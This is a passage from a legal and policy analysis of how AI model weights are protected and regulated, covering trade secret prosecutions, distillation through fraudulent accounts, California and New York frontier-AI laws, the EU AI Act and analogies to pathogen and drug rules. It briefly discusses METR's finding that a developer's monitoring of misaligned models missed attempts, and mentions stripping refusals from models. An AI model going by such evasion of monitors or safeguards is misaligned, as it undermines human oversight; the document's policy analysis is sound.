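The best-known American prosecution over stolen AI secrets concerned chips and data centres. No report of the case suggests that the defendant, Linwei Ding, took model weights. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

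The files included chip blueprints and described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) says they covered Google's own AI processors, its graphics processors and its networking cards.

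In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft counts, which require no link to a foreign state, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

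Like Sergey Aleynikov, Ding uploaded his employer's files to a server. Prosecutors could bring the same theft charge against someone who copied weights, though the size of the files would make the thief easier to notice. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, 100,000 times as much as the 20 megabytes that two thousand pages might take up.

In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, as well as on a Chinese investment firm and three related partnerships. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The department acted under a 2023 statute that covers foreigners who commit or benefit from a major theft of American trade secrets. If a foreign laboratory ran stolen American weights, the government could sanction it under the same statute without first winning a lawsuit.

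### Whether distillation is misappropriation

In a February 2026 letter to a House committee, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were collecting its models' outputs to train a competing model. OpenAI also described the use of "third-party routers", intermediaries that pass on requests (Computer Weekly). Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls distillation in general a "widely used and legitimate training method" (Fortune, 2026), but it objected to the use of networks of fake accounts to copy a competitor's model.

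By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect such campaigns, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Elon Musk admitted in court that his U.S. company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models too. After this testimony, the law firm Beck Reed Riden wrote that it knew of no published decision on whether distillation violates trade secret law.

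A developer that sues has to identify the secret the rival acquired. It can't easily point to the weights, because the rival never received them, or to individual answers, because it sends those to customers who have no duty to keep them confidential. The remaining option is to claim the model's behaviour as a whole. Beck Reed Riden quotes an analysis that defines the secret as "the aggregate of learned representations", which the developer offers only through controlled access.

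The best precedent for this theory is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife had a database of life insurance premiums, and members of the public could get individual quotes from it on a website. Its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this could be improper even though each quote was public. It reasoned that "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could" and compared the bot to aerial photography. In a 1970 case, another appeals court had found it improper for photographers to fly over a half-built chemical plant to learn its owner's process, even though they had not trespassed. Compulife won after a second trial, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld that result in 2024.

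Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could easily extend *Compulife* to distillation. The scale is comparable, but each quote was a piece of Compulife's database, so someone who collected enough of them had copied much of the secret itself. Sixteen million answers from Claude don't contain any of Claude's weights. The *Compulife* reasoning fits Carlini's experiment better, because his queries recovered actual numbers from the file.

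The volume is also less striking per account. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which an enthusiastic customer could reach in a few months. To find the total striking, a court would have to accept that the accounts belonged to a few coordinated operations, as Anthropic alleges.

The fake accounts may help developers more than the numbers do, because the DTSA lists "misrepresentation" among improper means. But lying to get something doesn't make it a secret, and a customer who gave a real name would have received the same answers. The terms of use are a weaker basis for a claim. The DTSA's list also includes breaching "a duty to maintain secrecy", but a promise not to train a competing model on the answers isn't a promise to keep them secret. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such no-training promises are enforceable even as contracts.

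The rival's main defence is that it reverse engineered a product on public sale. Companies have long bought competitors' goods, tested them and built their own versions. The developer can answer that reverse engineers normally possess the product, but that it deliberately kept its model on its own servers. The defence seems strong for a company that pays for ordinary accounts, and weaker for one that uses false identities to return after a ban.

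A broad rule against mass querying would also affect people who test models for safety, because they send large numbers of automated prompts and store the answers. Acquiring a secret by improper means is unlawful even if the person doesn't use it to compete, so a researcher couldn't rely on a good purpose. A court could avoid this problem by basing liability on deception and commercial copying instead of the number of queries.

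The developer would also struggle to prove its case. Beck Reed Riden points out that a defendant could claim it used the answers to check its own model's work, which involves the same kind of bulk querying as training. The developer would need evidence from inside the rival company. The DTSA can apply to a foreign company if an act furthering the misappropriation took place in the United States, and sending queries to American servers might be enough. But an American judge can't easily make a laboratory in Hangzhou hand over its training records or pay damages.

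In the EU, contracts may matter more. The trade secrets directive permits people to study and test publicly available products, but according to one of its recitals, a contract can forbid reverse engineering unless another law protects the practice. The software directive does so by giving lawful users a right to study programs. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* cites a 2012 CJEU ruling, *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, on that right. A European distiller might therefore have a reason to argue that weights are software. However, the right belongs to someone entitled to use a copy of the program, and a customer of a hosted model has no copy.

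If a rival releases a distilled model openly, a start-up may build a product on it without knowing where it came from. American law makes the start-up liable only if it knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained the secret improperly. Beck Reed Riden advises companies to check the origins of the models they use, though this is hard to do from the weights alone.

### Protection for the owner, not the public

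Trade secret law gives developers a reason to protect their weights, because a developer that takes no reasonable measures can't sue a thief under it. It imposes no other penalty for weak security, so any duty to secure weights for the public's sake has to come from other rules. If criminals steal weights from a badly protected server and use the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital has no trade secret claim against anyone. Trade secret law also doesn't require the developer to report the theft or pursue the thieves, and the developer may prefer to keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. Even measures that are reasonable for protecting a commercial lead may be far too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service.

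Secrecy also gives developers a reason to withhold information from the public. xAI cited this reason in opposing AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post documentation about their training data on their websites (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). The documentation must cover details such as where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the data or the weights.

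xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, at the end of December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that California was taking its property without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment, and forcing it to speak, contrary to the First. It also claimed that the law was unconstitutionally vague (LawAI).

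Judge Jesus Bernal allowed the case to continue but refused to block the law in the meantime. PPC Land explains that the takings claim was too abstract because xAI first had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. This weakens xAI's position only somewhat, since a competitor may have less unusual data or a vaguer summary.

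The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, also objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming information it got from other people as its own trade secret. That alone doesn't defeat the claim, because a company can have a trade secret in a selection of material even if each item is public, as Compulife did. xAI would have a good case if California demanded an exact list of its sources and the proportions in which it mixed them, but it has a poor one if the state only requires a sentence saying that the data includes public web pages and posts on X.

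Even if some of the information is secret, making a company disclose it isn't always a taking. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that disclosing pesticide data Monsanto had given a federal agency could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality, but not if Monsanto had submitted the data knowing that the agency might publish it. On that reasoning, xAI's claim is weakest for models it released after California passed AB 2013 in September 2024, and stronger for older models, which the law also covers. A federal appeals court went further in protecting trade secrets in 2002, when it struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand.

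xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief on California's side, which argues that the companies control nearly all information about how their systems work. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed another with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil-society groups. CAIDP expected a decision by the end of 2026. A broad ruling for xAI would make it harder to require developers to publish safety test results or descriptions of how they protect their weights, because they could call those secrets too.

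### Telling officials in confidence

Employees often know about safety problems that outsiders can't see. The DTSA gives them immunity from federal and state trade secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets included in a court filing under seal. For example, an engineer at an AI company could confidentially give an official a document showing that the company's monitoring misses most attempts to misuse its model, but the immunity would apply only if the engineer did so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

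| What the engineer does with the document | Does the DTSA immunity apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Gives it in confidence to a federal agency because she suspects the company lied to investors | Yes |
| Shows it to her lawyer for the same reason | Yes |
| Gives it to the agency because the practice is dangerous, though she knows it is legal | No |
| Sends it to a journalist or an independent testing group | No |

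The gap in the third row is serious for AI because few laws specify how well a developer must monitor its models. An engineer may therefore be right about a danger but have no violation to report. A California law passed in 2025 partly fills the gap by protecting certain employees of the largest developers when they warn state or federal authorities of a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The EU's directive is also broader, covering people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the public interest, and it doesn't limit them to telling officials.

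Trade secret law is a poor reason for refusing to show information to a regulator that has the power to demand it. A developer doesn't lose a secret by sharing it in confidence, and officials who receive secrets have to protect them. An American federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, and agencies can withhold them from journalists who request documents. The EU's trade secrets directive leaves governments free to require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. A developer can reasonably worry that a regulator's computers are easier to hack than its own, but that is a reason to let officials inspect the material at the company's offices rather than to refuse access.

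### What outside reviewers can see and publish

Most outside scrutiny of leading developers is voluntary, so each company decides who sees its secrets. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions, but METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the internal version. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), tended to agree in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

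So someone who read only the public report would have thought too well of the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, since a list of the attempts a monitor missed could help people evade it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review but left it unredacted, so readers could learn that the full evidence was less reassuring.

METR got much deeper access for its next project, a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish much less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings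 depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Scrutiny doesn't always require this much redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions it points out. The acceleration study was harder to publish because its evidence was about research methods, which competitors want to learn.

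Developers' case for secrecy is strongest for details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. A company that publishes which employees can reach its weights, how its servers detect large transfers and where its defences have failed helps thieves plan a theft. Publishing a more efficient training method could also help developers with weaker safeguards catch up. This second argument needs more care, because the same secrecy protects the company's profits and outsiders can't tell which motive matters more. Neither argument justifies hiding a conclusion, such as that monitoring is weaker than it looks, if the company can state it without the details.

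A British parliamentary committee is now testing how far the argument extends. On 27 November 2026 its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR study. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from Parliament.

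Byrne's offer meets most of Anthropic's objection, since a confidential copy wouldn't directly inform Anthropic's competitors. But a promise of confidentiality from members of Parliament is harder to enforce than one from a regulator, because no court can punish them for what they say in parliamentary proceedings. Anthropic could reduce the risk of disclosure by letting the committee read the study under supervision without keeping a copy.

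## Rules written for AI models and other candidate classifications

Trade secret law lets a developer choose who examines its model. Lawmakers who want a different result have started writing rules for AI models themselves, and the European Union, California and New York have all passed such laws since 2024. Because these laws name models or weights, nobody has to argue about whether a weight file is a good or a program. They can still apply too late, or to the wrong person. A classification that supports safety oversight should pass four tests:

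- It applies before anyone is harmed, because nobody can recall published weights.
- It covers a model whether people download it or use it remotely.
- It puts each duty on someone who can carry it out. A developer can test a model before release, but only the person running a downloaded copy can monitor what people do with it.
- It lets qualified outsiders examine the model, so the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's own account.

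### The model category in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats a "general-purpose AI model" as a category of its own, covering models that can competently do a wide range of tasks and can go into many different products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets this test but can only transcribe speech does not qualify.

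The EU's AI Act applies when a developer first makes a model available in the EU, and the Commission counts offering it through downloads, APIs, cloud services, chatbots or phone apps as making it available. A developer therefore has the same basic duties whether a customer in Lyon downloads the model or uses it on a server in Virginia. This avoids the difficulty the US government had in June, when it tried to treat remote use as an export.

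Internal use is less clear. The Commission counts it if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that uses a powerful model only to speed up its own research may fall outside the category, even though the model's weights would be just as attractive to thieves.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the current text of the provision, the law presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American control on weights. By the usual estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses it after about 17 trillion training tokens:

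6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁵

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so officials can hear about the model before its training ends.

Counting operations is as crude a measure here as it was in the American rule, but the AI Act offers two ways to correct it. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced. It can't rely on its safeguards to show this, and the duties apply while it makes its case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. It could use this power to cover a small model distilled from a much stronger one, but officials would first have to notice the model.

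Because each model is compared with the most advanced ones, the Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. A developer that releases a model in 2029 as capable as the best of 2026 might therefore persuade officials that it is no longer advanced, even though it would be just as able to help someone make a pathogen as the 2026 models were.

### Security and open weights

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run, so a developer should protect the weights long before release. Unlike trade secret law, this duty exists to protect the public.

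The Act relaxes some requirements for open weights. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model. It must still publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or makes large companies pay, but it can include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger the public.

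The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its obligations, but not if they present systemic risk. Under Recital 104, openness alone is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model. The 2025 American export rule, by contrast, left published weights uncontrolled no matter how capable the model was.

A duty to secure weights can't do much after they are published, however. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply, ends the security commitments when a developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also exempts a closed model from these commitments if it is less capable than one already available for download. After publication, the public relies on the separate duty to assess and reduce the risks, which a developer has to meet before it decides to publish.

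### Companies that modify a model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become responsible for the result under the AI Act. The Commission's test is whether:

computation used for the change > computation used for the original model ÷ 3

Suppose the original model has 500 billion parameters and took 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A hospital supplier would take on the developer's duties only if it used more than 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million tokens of medical text takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 100,000 times less than the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that companies will exceed this threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

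If the supplier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That is about a tenth of the true limit in this example, so a developer that keeps its figures private exposes its customers to more regulation.

The European Commission reasons that a change above the threshold alters the risks in ways the original developer couldn't foresee. That implies that developers should foresee smaller changes, such as someone removing a model's refusals. They can assess the risks before release by removing the refusals themselves and testing the resulting model. But once a stranger has removed them, nobody has a duty under the model rules that would help, because the stranger's change is far below the threshold and the developer has no access to the copy.

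A better test would be based on what the modification does. One criterion in the EU's new liability directive, for instance, is whether a change creates or increases a hazard. The AI Act could similarly make a company responsible if it removes safeguards or adds a dangerous ability, however little computing power it used. Criminals would ignore such a rule, but legitimate companies and the websites that host their models could follow it.

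### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

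The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 experts, a confidential channel for people who work with developers, and another for companies that build on their models. The EU rules allow more outside examination than the American state laws, because a developer can't keep the evaluators out by calling its weights a trade secret. But the Commission chooses the evaluators, and a university researcher has no right to run their own test on a closed model.

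Enforcement also depends on having enough staff who understand the technology. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model" that is adjusted through training and helps determine how inputs become outputs. Like the 2025 export entry, the definition also covers biases. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in the developer's own fine-tuning.

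Most of the duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. They must also follow it or pay a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that promises little can easily keep its promise, though journalists and customers will be able to see what it promised.

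SB 53 covers both hosted and downloadable models, because a developer "deploys" a model by letting others use, modify or copy it. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. This requirement partly covers models kept inside the laboratory, which may fall outside the AI Act.

The weakest part is the rule on stolen weights, which requires a developer to report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model in March and passes it to criminals, who use it in September to attack a hospital, killing a patient. On the plain wording, the developer does not have to report the theft in March, and by September it may have no way of knowing that the criminals used its model. The law's 24-hour deadline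 for imminent dangers does not close this gap, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which excludes a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

A separate chapter of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, on whistleblowers, has a wider definition that includes thefts causing damage to property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it doesn't require the company to report anything.

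Legislators also dropped an audit requirement. An earlier version of the bill, described by the California State Assembly, would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The enacted law requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, so a developer can still decide what those assessors see.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

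New York's original act was stronger than the amended version in two ways. It required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also made the theft, accidental release or escape of weights a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of such harm, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), drops the safeguards requirement and copies California's rule that a theft is reportable only if it leads to death or injury.

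Hochul's complaint about vagueness was fair when applied to "appropriate safeguards", but vagueness was a poor reason to weaken the rule on theft. Legislators could have made that rule more specific by requiring developers to report every confirmed copying of frontier weights.

In other respects New York's law is tougher than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A large developer also can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, except that nothing in the text lets officials reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

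A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system and can add reporting requirements. It might require developers to report thefts even if no one has been hurt yet. A developer would object that legislators deliberately chose a narrower duty, but the office could reasonably answer that the Act lets it seek further information that promotes safety.

New York's *Senate Bill 10373*, introduced in May 2026, would make large developers hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier, which would need state accreditation from 2029, would see unredacted documents and publish a summary. It would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, which is useful but doesn't show whether the framework is good enough.

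### Nuclear secrets

Some older laws control dangerous knowledge and materials much more tightly. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data covers information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate energy. Most government secrets are classified only when an official decides to classify them. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists unless the government has declassified it, even if a private physicist worked it out at home.

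Applied to AI, this approach would protect weights as soon as training gave a model a specified dangerous ability. The rule would apply whether the weights were on a company server or an employee's laptop, and the developer couldn't avoid it by delaying its paperwork.

The comparison fails because a physicist who draws a bomb design knows what the drawing is for, while a developer may discover what a model can do only after months of testing. A strict born-secret rule could therefore make engineers criminals for sharing a file whose abilities nobody had yet found. To avoid this, the rule would have to depend on a test result or a planned amount of training.

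Secrecy would also keep out many of the people who find problems, because only people with a security clearance and a need to know can see Restricted Data. A ban on sharing the weights wouldn't by itself restrict how customers used a hosted model.

The government has had trouble enforcing the category against publishers. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the order was constitutional. A law that made published weights secret would probably face the same free speech challenge and the same difficulty of suppressing information that is available elsewhere.

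### Dangerous pathogens

American laboratories must register with the government before possessing certain pathogens, such as the Ebola virus. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, applies to anyone who holds the material. Staff who handle it need a security check based on an FBI review. Inspectors visit the laboratories, which need approval before sending a sample to another registered laboratory.

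This is the best approach for protecting closed weights. Developers, cloud companies and customers with their own copies would each have to secure the copy they hold, and could pass it only to registered recipients. The duty would start when they received the file, so officials could act before an export, a sale or an injury.

The pathogen rules also deal with theft much better. The table compares what each law would require if someone had copied a frontier model's weights or stolen a vial of a listed pathogen, but nobody had yet been hurt.

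| Rules | Does the holder have to report? | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days, once the theft has caused death or injury |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | 72 hours, once the theft has caused death or injury |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the breach is serious | 5 days |
| US pathogen rules | Yes, even if the holder gets the vial back | Immediately |

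The government can also exempt a strain that is too weak to pose a severe threat, but the controls return if someone restores its virulence. A law on AI models could similarly exempt weights whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous knowledge, and end the exemption if someone fine-tuned that knowledge back in. This would suit fine-tuning far better than a rule based on counting operations.

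The pathogen programme could not be applied to AI models unchanged. Biologists can identify Ebola from its genome, but no sequence of numbers identifies a model as dangerous, so officials would need to test models' capabilities instead of relying on a list. The programme also has no rules for remote customers, because viruses aren't used remotely, so a regulator would need separate rules for models offered through an API.

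Published weights are the worst fit for this kind of control. The government controls laboratory reconstructions of the 1918 influenza virus, although scientists published its genome in 2005. Turning the published sequence into a virus takes a laboratory and considerable skill. Someone who downloads weights already has the finished model and needs only computers to run it, and registering everyone with a copy would be unworkable.

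### Medicines

A drug company must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective for a particular use before selling it. The company tests the drug on a few people first, then on larger groups. The FDA keeps watching for side effects after approval and can withdraw the drug.

Two parts of drug approval would help with AI. The company has to produce the evidence, which makes sense because it knows most about its product, and exposure grows in stages. A developer could give a model first to qualified testers, then to a limited group of customers, then to the public through an API, and publish the weights only if the earlier stages went well. The hosted release would work rather like a clinical trial for releasing the weights, since the developer can still switch a hosted model off.

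A drug trial measures how a medicine affects patients who want it to work. The main danger from an AI model may come from the one user in a million who spends weeks trying to defeat its safeguards. Trials with average users wouldn't reveal this danger, so evaluators have to attack the model deliberately, and they can never be sure they have found the best attack. A general-purpose model also has no single approved use against which to weigh its risks.

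A review like the FDA's would also be too slow for AI models. The FDA aims to review an entirely new drug within about a year of the application. Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate from October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months. After a year-long review, an American model might compete with several equally capable foreign ones that anyone could download. A regulator would have to decide within weeks and consider only the most serious risks.

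Rules on sale would also come too late to protect a model still in the laboratory, because thieves could steal it before anyone applies for approval. Approval for release would therefore need to be combined with rules on possession similar to those for pathogens.

### A temporary export entry

American officials could act sooner through export law. Mayer Brown suggested a temporary control-list entry, which would go into 0Y521, a holding category BIS uses for items that should be controlled but don't yet have their own entry. The Y is a placeholder for a letter showing the type of item, such as D for software or E for technology, so BIS would have to choose a letter for weights.

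An entry under 0D521 lasts a year unless BIS extends it, and companies generally need a licence to send the item anywhere except Canada. In 2020, BIS used the category for certain software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, so the category can cover AI products. BIS can also use it quickly, because it can act before agreeing a permanent control with other countries.

An 0Y521 entry could reduce the risk that dangerous weights reach a hostile government through a legitimate sale. It would do little else for oversight, because it would not change the rules for published weights or remote use, or give outsiders a right to test models. It would make sense as a stopgap while Congress wrote a better law.

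### Two proposals in Congress

Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill, which became public in October. Under the bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was imprecise.

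Putting the burden on the government protects developers from arbitrary orders. This works reasonably well for a hosted model, which the company can turn off later, but badly for open weights. When a developer posts the weights, the government may be able to show that the model could help someone make a weapon, but not that anyone is about to do so. By the time the danger is imminent, a court order would come too late. Congress could fix this by setting a lower standard for irreversible releases.

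Letting evaluators work without a licence would make it easier for small research groups to take part. But a developer could then pick a friendly or inexperienced evaluator unless the law set some standard for competence and independence.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

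A ban on development applies earlier than any other proposal here, so the difference between downloads and remote access hardly matters. But the precursor traits are hard to define. If they include things that ordinary models already do, as the article's title implies, the law would be far too broad. If they include only traits that appear after training, a developer might break the law before it could know that its model had them. Officials would still need a way to examine models for illegal traits, and a ban on new work wouldn't remove weights already public.

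### Regulating each component

Nobel and colleagues argue that laws are wrong to treat a whole AI system as either open or closed. They divide it into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application, and the people involved. A developer can open some of these and close others, and each choice has different drawbacks. They criticise both the EU AI Act and the main American government report on open models for concentrating on weights.

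This approach is especially good at putting duties on people who can carry them out. If a counselling app is built on a downloaded model, for example, the original developer could test the weights and disclose what the model was trained to refuse. The cloud company could check who rents very large amounts of computing power. The app's owner could keep records of dangerous conversations and let investigators see them.

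It also gives outsiders better access, because a developer could show them its system prompt or incident records while keeping its weights secret. For many safety problems, those materials would be more informative than the weights.

The drawback is complexity, because dangerous abilities often come from a combination, such as a capable model connected to a tool that lets it run code. Each company might show that its own part met the rules while nobody examined the whole. Someone would need to be responsible for testing the finished system, most obviously the company that offers it to users. When a person runs the weights at home, no such company exists, so the only reliable time to test is before the developer releases the file.

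### Large firms, political pressure and licences

Many of these ideas would require some form of permission, and critics of licensing worry that this would favor large companies, which can afford lawyers, testers and long delays, while a start-up may run out of money waiting. A leading developer's call for regulation also looks suspicious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, wrote in June that the government should be able to block models that outside testing finds unacceptably dangerous.

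The expense matters less if a licence covers only the largest models. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations on chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and each chip costs $2 an hour:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million

If testing and paperwork cost $5 million, they add less than 4% to the cost of training, so a company that can pay for the training can afford them too. The same $5 million would ruin a university group that fine-tunes an open model, so the law should exempt such groups unless they give the model a dangerous ability.

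Exempting small companies by revenue is riskier. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic risks. A ten-person company could build such a model by distilling a leading one, with almost no revenue. Rules based on capability tests would cover that company, and the government could pay for the tests so that the cost didn't keep small firms out.

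Recent evidence supports the worry about politics. Rozenshtein recounts that the Pentagon had tried to brand Anthropic a "supply chain risk" before the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' comparably capable models. When the order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it vindicated his decision to stop working with the company. This does not prove that officials acted for political reasons, since they also had a report of a serious bypass, but the order set no public standard for checking their decision.

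The government has this power even without a licensing law for AI. It had no such law when it issued the June order, so it used an export statute. A good licensing law could limit favouritism by requiring published standards, short deadlines and quick appeals, which would also help it survive a free speech challenge. Amodei also called for safeguards of this kind. An independent body could run the tests, so that the officials who decide couldn't also choose the evidence.

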